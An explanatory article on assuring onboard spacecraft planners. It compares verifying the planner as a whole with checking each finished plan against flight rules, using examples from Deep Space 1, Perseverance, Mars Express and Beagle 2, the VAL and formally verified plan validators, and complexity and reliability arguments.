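# Verifying the planner or checking each plan in space autonomy

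## What is the difference between verifying a planner and checking its plans?

Most spacecraft carry out command sequences that people on Earth have written and reviewed. A few carry a planner, software that turns goals and a starting state into a plan. A plan is a set of activities, with times or time windows, that should reach the goals. NASA first gave an onboard planner control of a spacecraft in 1999, when the Remote Agent experiment ran aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023.

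The advantage of an onboard planner is that it can respond when people on Earth cannot. A radio signal takes up to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and activities there often finish earlier or later than forecast. According to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, Perseverance's planner revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and again when an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time. The rover acts on the new schedule without waiting for anyone to read it. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, an account of how engineers tested that planner, stress that it has to work without immediate human oversight. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, say they tested Deep Space 1's planner so heavily because nobody could step in between the writing of a plan and its execution.

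When no person reads the plans, engineers can try to establish before launch that the planner never produces a harmful one, or they can add a simpler second program, called a plan checker, that tests whether each finished plan satisfies a stated specification. Both approaches aim at safe plans, but only the first requires a claim about every plan the planner could produce.

### Engine, domain model and executive

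A planner consists of a planning engine, which is the general search or scheduling code, and a domain model, which describes one particular spacecraft's activities, its resources and the constraints on them. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, note that the engine stays largely the same across applications and that most errors turn up in the domain models, which are specific to each application. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, compares the engine to a compiler. Just as a C programmer trusts the compiler and worries about the program, somebody who builds a planner for a new spacecraft should be able to trust the engine and worry about the model.

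*The Challenge of Verification and Validation of Automated Planning Systems* (Frank, 2013) illustrates a domain model with one activity, a slew, which is a turn from one pointing direction to another. In the model, the slew takes ten minutes and uses two units of battery charge, and the battery must hold at least two units. At the start and throughout the slew, the computer must be on, the radio link must be up, and the angle to the Sun must be at least 45 degrees. A turn from a navigation satellite to the Moon meets every condition with four units in the battery, but not with 1.5.

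Real models hold many such entries. The model for LADEE, a NASA lunar orbiter, had about 12,000 lines and covered 122 activities. Models still simplify what the spacecraft does. On the spacecraft, a "slew" is a series of commands that select, enable and fire thrusters, but the plan contains none of those commands.

The executive is the program that fills in the detail and carries out a plan by issuing commands. It may also have some freedom over timing. Perseverance's executive can start an activity earlier when the previous one finishes early, or delay it when resources run short.

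The requirements are the conditions that spacecraft engineers say every plan must satisfy, stated separately from the domain model. Many are flight rules, which are operating restrictions that protect the spacecraft. A typical flight rule is "Never point the camera at the Sun."

### One plan or every plan

Verifying a planner means showing that, for every permitted input, any plan it produces is safe. This property is usually called soundness, and it is always relative to a specification, since a proof or test needs a definition of "safe". Checking a plan shows only that that one plan is safe for a particular starting state and set of goals, and the planner's next plan may be unsafe.

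If engineers could establish that every plan a planner produces is correct, a plan checker would find no errors. This is hard to establish because a planner can have so many possible inputs and outputs. Smith and colleagues put the number for the Remote Agent planner in the billions. Engineers can look for a proof that covers them all, or they can test a sample and argue that it represents the rest. Testing also aims to show that every plan is correct, but it provides confidence rather than proof.

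The claim about the planner covers only permitted inputs, and engineers have to say before launch which starting states and goals those include. Yet part of Pecheur's case for putting such software on spacecraft is that it can build action sequences for situations that nobody anticipated at design time. A list of permitted inputs is likely to leave out exactly those situations.

A plan checker examines one actual plan from one actual starting state, which is a much smaller task than verifying the planner. The checker itself must be correct, but it is usually a far smaller program than the planner. Its disadvantage is that it finds defects later. Engineers who find a defect while verifying a planner can repair it on the ground, whereas a checker finds the same defect in flight, while the spacecraft is waiting for a plan.

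### From the engine to the spacecraft

Suppose that a planner does produce only safe plans. Why would that be so? Smith and colleagues reason along a chain with three links:

1. The engine enforces the domain model, so no plan breaks a constraint that the model contains.
2. The domain model entails the requirements, so any plan that the model allows also satisfies them.
3. The requirements are complete and correct for the real spacecraft.

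Let E be the set of plans the engine can output, M those the domain model allows, R those that satisfy the requirements, and F those the real spacecraft can carry out safely. The chain is E ⊆ M ⊆ R ⊆ F, and each inclusion is one link.

Frank's slew shows how each link can break by itself. The first link breaks if a bug in the engine makes it schedule the turn with 1.5 units in the battery when the model requires two. The second breaks if the engine works correctly but the modeller has included only the line that tests the Sun angle at the start of the turn, and left out the one that keeps it at 45 degrees or more throughout. A turn from the Moon to the Sun then satisfies the model because it begins at 45 degrees, but it ends with the spacecraft pointing straight at the Sun. The third link breaks if the engine and model are both faultless but a thruster has a temperature limit that nobody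 wrote down.

Verification asks whether software meets its specification, and validation asks whether it meets the need behind the specification. Chien (2022) draws this distinction in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, and Pecheur contrasts doing things right with doing the right things. In this usage, verification covers the first two links in the chain and validation covers the third. The boundary depends on which document one treats as the specification, however. Parjan and Gaines, for example, count agreement with the requirements as part of validation. Plan checkers are also often called "plan validators", although they compare a plan with a written specification, which is verification.

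Verifying the planner covers the first two links for all permitted inputs. Specialists can examine an engine once for many missions, but each mission has to examine its own domain model. Strictly speaking, engineers only need E to lie inside R. This is a weaker condition than both links holding, because a flaw in the model does no harm if the engine never produces a plan that exposes it. Testers check this weaker condition on a sample of plans when they compare the engine's output directly with the requirements.

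What a plan checker can catch depends on what it compares the plan with. If it uses the domain model, it can only check whether the plan obeys that model. It will catch the slew with too little charge but miss the slew into the Sun, because the constraint missing from the model is also missing from the check. Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating a model against itself, so they wrote a second specification in formal logic and had spacecraft experts review an English translation of it.

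A checker with separate requirements of this kind can skip the first two links. If the plan lies in R, it doesn't matter for this plan whether the engine enforced the model or whether the model entailed the requirements. This is the most useful thing about plan checking, but the checker doesn't examine anything the separate requirements leave out.

Neither strategy checks the third link, whether the requirements fit the spacecraft. People have to judge that, and much of what they work from is prose. In *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues describe an example from NASA's human spaceflight programme. In a typical six months, flight controllers for the International Space Station managed about 1,000 general flight rules and another 100 for specific flights. One rule requires the crew to switch off amateur radios during spacewalks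 because the transmissions can degrade the spacesuits' radio links. Staff wrote the rules in Microsoft Word, and other staff read them and configured the planning and monitoring tools by hand. Barreiro and colleagues call this slow and prone to error. Similar hand translation can introduce mistakes into a domain model or a checker's specification.

### When no plan arrives

According to Smith and colleagues, a planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing no plan within the time allowed. They call producing a plan in time "convergence". The Remote Agent planner typically had one to four hours.

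A sound planner can still fail to find a plan when one exists. A planner that never returned anything would be sound, because it would never return an unsafe plan. A good domain model is no guarantee either, because, as Pecheur points out, engines search with partial, heuristic methods that can miss an existing plan. Since the number of candidate plans grows exponentially, Smith and colleagues expected that there would always be some inputs with a plan that the software could not find in time. They therefore aimed only for convergence on all of the most likely inputs and on a high proportion of the others.

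Perseverance's planner avoids most of the search by placing activities in order of priority and never undoing a placement. Chien reports a proof that this procedure always terminates, but the schedule may leave out activities that a more thorough search would have fitted in.

A plan checker can reject a bad plan but cannot supply a replacement, so a rejection leaves the spacecraft without a plan. That is better than having a bad plan if the spacecraft has a fallback state, a safe condition in which it can wait. Remote Agent's executive put Deep Space 1 into an idle state before requesting the first plan, and the spacecraft could remain there indefinitely without harm. After a fault it could not recover from, the executive would drop the plan, return the spacecraft to an idle state and request a new plan. A descending lander has no comparable state, so a late plan may be as bad as a wrong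 one.

### Where a check can run

Real missions mix the two strategies. Chien finds that proofs, design reviews, testing, checks during operation and operating procedures are all used across NASA's autonomous spacecraft, with testing and reviews taking most of the effort. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) recommends a mixture for newer AI-based controllers too, with a series of ground tests followed by monitoring in flight. Mixing the strategies is easy partly because a plan checker can serve either one, depending on where it runs.

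A plan checker can help verify the planner during testing on the ground. It acts as a test oracle, a program that decides whether a test's output is correct. The plans it checks will never fly, so its verdicts matter mainly as combined evidence about the planner, and a failure leads to a bug report.

A check can also run on the ground just before uplink, the transmission of commands to the spacecraft. At this stage, NASA JPL's *FRESH* checks command sequences, which are closer than a plan to what the spacecraft executes, against the mission's flight rules. A mission can have hundreds to thousands of these rules, too many for operators to check by hand in the time they have. Nearly all of them can be at least partly reduced to a few simple patterns, such as "do not send command X in condition Y". If the tool finds a violation, operators can correct the sequence before they send it. But this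 works only if the sequence exists on the ground. When Perseverance's planner rewrites the schedule in the middle of a Martian day, operators have had no chance to check the new version. They could check only the activities and constraints they sent to the planner.

Only an onboard check can examine every plan from an onboard planner before it takes effect. Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite with its own planner, had something close to this in its executive. Chien describes how engineers generated the executive's checks automatically from the planner's own descriptions of activities and resources. These checks are much better at catching plans that violate the descriptions than at catching mistakes in the descriptions, because they inherit those mistakes. The satellite's basic flight software and hardware could also enforce flight rules.

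An onboard checker has to run on whatever computing power the mission can spare, which may be little. Perseverance's planner, for example, shares a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the flight software. The checker also has to work without an operator to consult, so engineers have to decide before launch whether the system should respond to a rejected plan by planning again or by switching to the fallback state.

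## How does a plan checker work?

A plan checker simulates the plan. It starts from the spacecraft's initial state, steps through the activities in time order, and tests at each step whether the specification allows what comes next. The planner has already chosen the activities and their times, so in the basic case the checker doesn't need to search for them.

Most published checkers read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning researchers proposed as a common standard in 1998. The best known is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). They built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing planners.

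### Replaying the plan

The checker needs a specification, a starting state with a set of goals, and the plan. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, set out the core of the procedure in a few dozen lines of pseudo-code. With resource limits added, it runs as follows:

1. **Read the plan.** Confirm that the specification defines every activity, that each activity refers to objects of the right type, and that its duration falls within the permitted range.
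2. **Order the events.** Split each activity into a start event and an end event, and sort all the events by time.
3. **Test the conditions.** At each event, compare the current state with what the activity needs in order to start or end.
4. **Apply the effects.** Remove the facts that the event makes false, add the ones it makes true, and update quantities such as battery charge.
5. **Test limits and overlaps.** Between events, confirm that every resource stays within its limits and that no forbidden pair of activities is running.
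6. **Test the goals.** After the last event, confirm that the final state satisfies all of them.

If any test fails, the checker rejects the plan.

Step 4 updates the state using set operations. Let S be the set of facts that hold just before some moment, D the facts that the events at that moment make false, and A the facts they make true. The new state is (S \ D) ∪ A.

### A battery, a camera and a transmitter

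Consider a spacecraft with a full 60 Wh battery, which must stay above 30 Wh. The camera and transmitter may never run together, and the camera must be warm before it takes an image. The goals are one image and one completed transmission. The plan has three activities:

- heat the camera from minute 0 to minute 12, at 20 W
- take the image from minute 12 to minute 18, at 30 W
- transmit from minute 30 to minute 50, at 60 W

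Energy is power multiplied by time, so heating uses 20 × 12/60 = 4 Wh, the image uses 3 Wh and the transmission uses 20 Wh. Heating ends and the image starts at minute 12, and this simple checker processes the end of heating first.

| Minute | Event | What the checker tests | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heating starts | Transmitter is off | 60 Wh |
| 12 | Heating ends, image starts | Camera is warm, transmitter is off | 56 Wh |
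| 18 | Image ends | Battery has stayed above 30 Wh | 53 Wh |
| 30 | Transmission starts | Camera is off | 53 Wh |
| 50 | Transmission ends | Battery has stayed above 30 Wh, both goals hold | 33 Wh |

The plan passes with 3 Wh to spare. The checker only needs to test the battery at the events because each activity draws constant power, so the charge falls in a straight line between events and is lowest at the end of each interval. A transmission that ran until minute 55 would fail because the charge would reach 30 Wh at minute 53.

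If the 20-minute transmission is moved to minute 15, the sorted events fall at minutes 0, 12, 15, 18 and 35. The check runs as before until minute 15, when the battery holds 54.5 Wh and the transmitter is due to start. The camera is still taking its image until minute 18, so the checker rejects the plan at minute 15. It could report the time, the activity and the broken rule.

Checking the energy budget would not have caught this error, because the three activities still use 27 Wh in total and the battery would still end at 33 Wh. Only the timing is wrong, so the checker has to replay the events rather than just add up totals.

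### What VAL adds

An earlier PDDL checker by Drew McDermott accepted only plans whose steps follow one another. VAL handles activities that last for some time and overlap. A modeller can attach conditions to the start, the end, or the whole of an activity. VAL tests a condition on the whole activity, called an invariant, between every pair of neighbouring events while the activity runs.

PDDL is also stricter than the simple checker because it doesn't allow events at the same instant to interfere. Two events interfere if one changes a fact that the other needs as a condition, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes. The battery plan breaks this rule because the image needs a warm camera at the same instant that heating ends and makes the camera warm. Starting the image a moment later solves the problem. VAL lets users set the minimum gap between such events, and Abdulaziz and Koller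 point out that too large a value makes it reject otherwise valid plans.

The larger addition is continuous change. A solar-powered spacecraft charges its battery while its instruments drain it, and the charge can follow a curve. At each event, VAL tests the invariants over the whole interval since the last event, then updates the continuously changing quantities, and then applies the event's instantaneous effects.

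An invariant on a curve can hold at both end points and still fail between them. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so the invariant would pass a check of the two end points, but at t = 1 the expression equals −1. VAL therefore has to find every root of the expression, meaning every time at which it crosses zero.

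The checker also has to work out the curve from the rates of change in the model. One quantity's rate may depend on another quantity, as a car's distance depends on its speed and its speed on its acceleration. Howey and colleagues prove that every curve is a polynomial if no rate depends on its own quantity, even indirectly, and the rates use only basic arithmetic without division by a changing quantity. A battery that charges more slowly as it fills up breaks the first condition and can produce an exponential curve. VAL could handle some exponentials, and its developers were experimenting with numerical approximation for other cases. With approximation, the verdict on a plan that runs close to a limit depends partly on the size of the numerical error.

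These features came out of work on Beagle 2, a small lander that failed on arrival at Mars in December 2003. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox (2005) used a model of Beagle 2 that had grown to nearly 70 types of action to study how software could help people plan a lander's day. Beagle 2 was designed to operate so close to its power limits that modelling its charge as a series of steps would have been too crude.

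In one example, an operator scheduled a long series of microscope images of a rock called "peanuts". VAL rejected the plan because nothing had focused the microscope or moved the arm into position. The software proposed adding a focusing activity and an arm movement. The new focusing activity had an unmet condition of its own, but Howey and colleagues deliberately did not let the tool keep repairing the plan by itself, so that the operator could accept, reject or change each round of repairs.

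VAL remains in use two decades later, including in research on language models that plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses it as one of the acceptance tests for plans with and without durations and numbers. The validator in *SCOPE* (2026) follows VAL's design and returns the position of the failing action, the missing facts it required and the goals left unmet. VAL does not cover all of PDDL, though, and *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) reports ruling it out because it did not support language features the study needed.

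### Plans with flexible times

So far every activity has had one start time, but some planners give a window of start times and leave the exact time to the executive. If the transmission may start anywhere from minute 15 to minute 40, this flexible plan contains both the schedule that failed and the one that passed.

Whether such a plan is valid depends on what sets the times. If the executive controls all of them and can identify a good choice, one safe schedule may be enough. If the environment determines how long an activity takes, every possible schedule has to be safe. Replaying them one by one soon becomes impractical, since ten activities with ten possible start times each give ten billion combinations.

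*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) uses model checkers, programs that explore every state a described system can reach. It studies MrSPOCK, a ground-based planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. MrSPOCK's plans consist of timelines, each recording how one feature of the mission changes over time. For example, the spacecraft's operating mode changes between science, communication, maintenance and turning. Science has to take place around the orbit's closest point to Mars, and 90 minutes of maintenance around the farthest point. Communication has to take place while a ground station is available.

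One plan checker translates the domain model and the plan into automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. One automaton for each timeline holds the permitted changes and durations, and another steps through the planned values. An observer automaton has two states, "OK" and "violated". It switches to "violated" if, for example, science begins when the spacecraft is not at its closest point, or if the planned and actual modes differ.

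For a plan with fixed times, the model checker then tests the formula AG(observer = OK), where "A" means on every possible run and "G" means at every moment. For a flexible plan, whose times can fall anywhere in their windows, Cesta and colleagues propose EG(observer = OK) as a first test, where "E" means on at least one possible run. The transmission with the wide window would pass this test but fail the AG version, because a start at minute 15 breaks a rule. Cesta and colleagues also describe a formula that tests whether a science activity can finish safely whatever its start time.

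All this takes more computation than a replay, because the number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the size of the description. Cesta and colleagues timed two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, on plans covering one to ten days with 45 to 335 tasks. UPPAAL was faster, partly because it has built-in clocks and constructs states only as it needs them. These plans had fixed times, so the timings are a poor guide to how long it takes to check plans with wide time windows.

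The check found a real bug in MrSPOCK. Maintenance periods on Mars Express must be two to five orbits apart, but MrSPOCK could produce plans that broke this rule. The developers had left the rule out of the domain model because a separate part of the solver was supposed to handle it, and a fault in the optimisation step allowed plans that violated it. A checker that used only the domain model would have passed those plans.

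### Why checking costs less than planning

A plan with fixed times and k activities has 2k start and end events, and at most k activities are in progress at any one of them. The checker therefore tests at most about 2k² sets of conditions. For 300 activities that is 180,000 sets, which is a small job even for an old processor.

In classical planning, a plan is a sequence of instantaneous actions. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, note that checking such a plan takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined size of the model and plan. By contrast, Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists at all is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve in a polynomial amount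 of memory, however long it takes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. Bylander's result holds even when each action has only two conditions and two effects, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues point out in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

Checking a plan is quick relative to its length, but the plan can be enormous. A model with n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ states, and one can write a model that forces the spacecraft through all of them, like a binary counter. With 20 facts, the shortest plan has 1,048,575 steps. Real spacecraft plans are much shorter. If engineers cap the length at a modest number, deciding whether a plan exists falls into NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the plan may still be very hard. These are worst-case results, though, and heuristics often find plans quickly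 in practice.

Checking a plan takes little computation because the plan itself is the evidence. A planner's report that no plan is possible comes with no comparable evidence. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain that a certificate for such a claim can be exponentially long in the worst case. They built a system that produces and checks these certificates for problems whose actions have durations. An ordinary plan checker can confirm that a plan works, but it cannot show engineers whether a planner that returned nothing was correct.

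Checking a plan usually takes little computation, and hierarchical planning is the main exception. The planner starts with a high-level task, such as "survey the crater", and uses a library of methods to break it down into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. A plan is valid only if these methods can produce it from the initial task. The finished list of actions doesn't show which methods were used, so the checker has to find a suitable breakdown itself.

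Suppose two observation tasks both include heating, imaging and transmitting, and the plan mixes their actions together. The checker must work out which action belongs to which observation, and the possible assignments multiply as the number of tasks and methods grows. Behnke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even when actions have no conditions or effects, so the difficulty comes entirely from reconstructing the hierarchy. When every method puts its tasks in a strict order, checking takes only polynomial time, because it amounts to parsing a sentence with a grammar.

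Checking a hierarchical plan is harder when the model uses variables, such as "turn from x to y", instead of listing every possible turn. In *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) showed that checking a plan directly against such a model is EXPTIME-complete, which means it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. The problem drops to PSPACE-complete if no method can make a task disappear without adding any actions, a condition met by 8 of the 11 partially ordered domains in the 2023 planning competition. Putting the tasks in a strict order no longer makes checking easier for models with variables.

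To check safety, a spacecraft's checker can often replay the actions and test the flight rules without reconstructing the hierarchy. Whether the battery stays above 30 Wh, for example, usually doesn't depend on whether the actions came from an approved task breakdown. The checker would need the hierarchy only if the requirements said that certain tasks must follow an approved procedure.

### Who checks the checker?

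Like any software, a checker can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could accept wrong plans. For example, an action might require the relation P to hold between objects named OA and OB, when the state contains only P between O and AOB. These are different facts, but both pairs of names spell "OAOB" when run together, and VAL treated them as the same and accepted the action.

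It also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without conditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. A second checker, INVAL, which Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the language definition more closely, could run forever on some correct inputs. If a checker crashes or hangs on a spacecraft, the plan goes unchecked. Apart from the crashes, these faults had not shown up on the competition's benchmark problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich found them with other inputs and reported them to the developers.

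Their alternative was a checker with a mathematical proof of correctness. They wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They first defined what makes a plan valid, then wrote an efficient checking program, and finally proved this theorem:

check_plan(P, π) succeeds ⇔ P is well-formed and π is a valid plan for P

P is the planning problem, including its domain model, and π is the plan. The theorem works in both directions, so the program accepts every valid plan and no invalid ones. But a person still has to read the definition of "valid" and agree with it. That definition takes 50 lines in Isabelle/HOL, while the code that does the same job takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved that their definition agrees with an older mathematical account of planning, which makes an error in it less likely.

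The proof did not make the checker impractically slow. On most of the benchmark domains, it ran about as fast as VAL. In one of the worst cases, its slowest run took about eight times as long as VAL's slowest, but only a tenth as long as INVAL's.

Abdulaziz and Koller extended the approach to activities with durations, which meant dealing with problems in the definition of PDDL. For instance, PDDL lets a modeller say that an object has "either" of two types, and people had interpreted this in several ways. The original definition of a valid plan was also hard to read as a specification because it was close to being a checking algorithm. It placed each invariant test exactly halfway between two events, although any point between them would do. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a simpler definition and proved that their checker implements it. Their checker also uses exact fractions for times, so it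 needs no minimum gap between events.

They then compared it with VAL on plans that two planners produced for problems from the 2014 competition. The two checkers agreed on every plan. The proved checker was consistently slower but never took more than a second.

Neither checker's proof covers the parser, which turns the text of the plan into data, so a parsing error could still lead to a wrong verdict. The proofs also cover only part of PDDL. The 2022 checker could reject the transmission at minute 15, because true-or-false facts can describe the clash between camera and transmitter. It cannot represent a battery's charge, so it could not test the 30 Wh limit. To test that limit, engineers would have to extend the proof or use a checker such as VAL, which has no such proof.

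## Why does checking plans leave less software to trust?

Adding a plan checker leaves engineers with less software to trust because the planner no longer has to be correct. The checker is one more program that can have bugs, but an unsafe plan from a faulty planner reaches the executive only if the checker is faulty too.

The trusted base of a safety claim is everything that must be correct for the claim to hold. A program belongs to it if a fault in that program could make the claim false, however carefully people wrote it. Suppose the claim is that the executive never receives a plan that breaks the requirements. The two strategies then depend on different things:

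| Must it be correct? | Verify the planner | Check each plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planning engine | Yes | No |
| Domain model | Yes | Only if the checker uses it |
| Plan checker | No | Yes |
| Code that blocks rejected plans | No | Yes |
| Written requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Data on the starting state | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler, operating system, processor | Yes | Yes |

Engineers who verify the planner also depend on their evidence. If they test it, they need a reliable test oracle and a good argument that the tested inputs represent the rest. If they prove it correct, they need a sound proof tool and a proof that applies to the code that runs on the spacecraft.

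### Why the planner drops out

The argument for plan checking needs only one property of the checker. Let s be the starting state, g the goals and p a plan:

Check(s, g, p) = accept ⇒ p meets the specification for s and g

Now put the planner inside a slightly larger program:

1. Run the planner on s and g.
2. If it returns no plan, release nothing.
3. If it returns a plan p, run the checker on p.
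4. If the checker accepts p, release it. Otherwise release nothing.

This program releases a plan only in step 4, after the checker has accepted it, and the checker accepts only plans that meet the specification. So every released plan meets the specification, which makes the combined program sound. This is true however the planner found the plan, even if it has a broken heuristic or chooses activities at random.

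Engineers can change the planner without redoing the safety argument. They still have to test whether the new version finds plans in time, because the argument covers soundness, not convergence.

The checker also needs to guarantee only that the plans it accepts are valid, so it can reject some good plans and still be trusted. Of the faults that Abdulaziz and Lammich found in VAL, the dangerous one is therefore the confusion of object names that led it to accept wrong plans. If a checker rejects a valid plan or crashes, the spacecraft is only left without a plan, as long as the surrounding code treats a crash as a rejection.

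A bug in the planner can still defeat the check if it overwrites the checker's memory or alters the plan after the check. This is a practical concern because the planner and checker may well share a computer on a spacecraft. Engineers therefore have to isolate the two programs and make sure that the executive receives exactly the copy that the checker read. They also have to trust whatever provides that isolation.

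### The same argument for compilers

Compiler researchers worked out this reasoning in detail. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a program that engineers have already verified. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman published translation validation, a method in which a separate validator compares each compiled program with its source. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy (2009) writes the wrapped compiler as a short function with the same structure as the four steps above. If the validator is proved correct, the combination gives as strong a guarantee as a compiler that is itself proved correct. Leroy recommends this approach only if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

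Leroy's own compiler, CompCert, relies mostly on verifying the compiler itself rather than checking each output. It translates a large subset of C, with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14% define the compilation algorithms and 76% are the correctness proof.

For one difficult step, choosing registers, the CompCert compiler checks the result instead of relying on a proof of the code that produces it. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots for values in use, and two values that the program needs at the same time cannot share one. Choosing registers well is a version of graph colouring, in which neighbouring points must get different colours. Good solutions are hard to find, but checking one only requires looking at each pair of neighbours. Leroy left the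 colouring code unproved and wrote a simple program, which he proved correct, to test its answer. If the test fails, compilation stops.

Other researchers have made the untrusted program supply evidence with its answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer surveyed such programs in *Certifying algorithms* (2011). For example, a program that decides whether two colours are enough for a graph can return either a colouring or a loop with an odd number of points, which needs a third colour. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a small proof checker before using the program. Leroy notes that the recipient then has to trust only the proof checker.

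The checker can verify a plan with fixed times by replaying it, so it needs no extra evidence. Evidence would help with hierarchical plans, where the checker may otherwise have to reconstruct how the planner broke down each task. The planner could send that breakdown with the plan, and the checker would then only have to confirm each step. If the breakdown were wrong, the checker would reject the plan.

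Wang and Abdulaziz use this approach to show that no plan exists. An unverified model checker does the search and produces a certificate, which is then checked by a program that has been proved correct, so the model checker itself doesn't have to be trusted. AI models wrote more than 99% of the roughly 15,800 lines that extended the system to numeric quantities. This is safe for the proofs, because Isabelle's small core checks every step regardless of who or what wrote it, but a person still has to read the definitions.

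### How many defects might each program contain?

Chien puts Perseverance's planner at about 56,000 lines of code and cites several surveys of residual defects, those that remain after testing and release. Multiplying the line count by the defect rates in those surveys gives a rough estimate of how many residual defects a planner of that size might contain.

For comparison, Asai (2021), in *ArriVAL*, offers a complete plan checker in 941 lines of Common Lisp, written with clarity as the main aim.

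| Software surveyed | Defects per 1,000 lines | In 56,000 lines | In 941 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Broad reliability survey | 1.4 | 78 | 1.3 |
| Military systems | 5–55 | 280–3,080 | 5–52 |

Leaving out the military survey, the planner would have roughly 6 to 78 remaining defects and the checker about one at most.

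This comparison favors the checker too much, because ArriVAL handles only classical plans and could not check a schedule of overlapping activities. The proved checker that Abdulaziz and Koller built can, and Wang and Abdulaziz put it at about 6,500 lines, including definitions and proofs. Even if every line counts as ordinary code, the same rates give about 0.7 to 9 defects. A checker for a rover would be longer still, because it would also have to account for battery charge, temperatures and pointing directions. The planner might then be several times the size of the checker, rather than 60 times.

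The averages come from other projects, and nobody has counted the defects that remain in Perseverance's planner. The highest rate in the table is 550 times the lowest, so the choice of survey matters far more than the exact line count. A line of Lisp can also do more than a line of C. The arithmetic also counts all defects equally, although many planner defects would only make a schedule less efficient, while one checker defect in the wrong place can let an unsafe plan through.

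Some of the 56,000 lines may also still need to be trusted, because any code that moves an activity after the check can invalidate the check's result. According to Chien, Perseverance's planner uses flexible execution, which partly takes on the role of an executive.

Line counts also don't measure mistakes in the requirements. Chien reports that most anomalies in Earth Observing One's autonomy software, which had more than 100,000 lines, were systems-engineering problems that showed up in the software rather than core coding errors such as bad memory allocation.

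The advantage of a checker depends on keeping it simple. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that VAL partly defeats its purpose because its C++ implementation of complicated rules is hard to inspect. They also object to translating a plan into temporal logic and running a model checker, because one must then trust both the translator and the model checker. The same objection applies to the automata that Cesta and colleagues used for plans with flexible times. Richer plans need more complicated checkers, and at some point the checker may be little easier to trust than the planner.

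### Multiplying two probabilities

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives a reliability bound for systems that pair a complex part with a simple one, such as a planner with a checker. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

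Experiments with separately written programs have shown that two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. If each system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, we should expect both to fail together on more than 1 in a million. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

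Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple system is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a system with no such fault "perfect". Whether a system is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, however hard the demand is.

Let A be the complex system and B the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then:

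P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The inequality holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. The equality holds because, for given values of p_A and p_B, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as if it failed every time A did.

For a spacecraft, A is the planner, and it fails when it produces an unsafe plan. B is the checker, which is imperfect if there is any unsafe plan that it would accept. If the planner fails on 1 in 1,000 requests and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance of releasing an unsafe plan is at most:

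1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per request

The 1 in 100 is the chance that the checker is imperfect, not the share of unsafe plans it misses. Over 10,000 requests, this planner would produce about ten unsafe plans. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and stops them all, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the bound is calculated as if all ten get through. On average, 0.1 unsafe plans get through, but the risk comes mostly from a single uncertainty about the checker that existed before launch.

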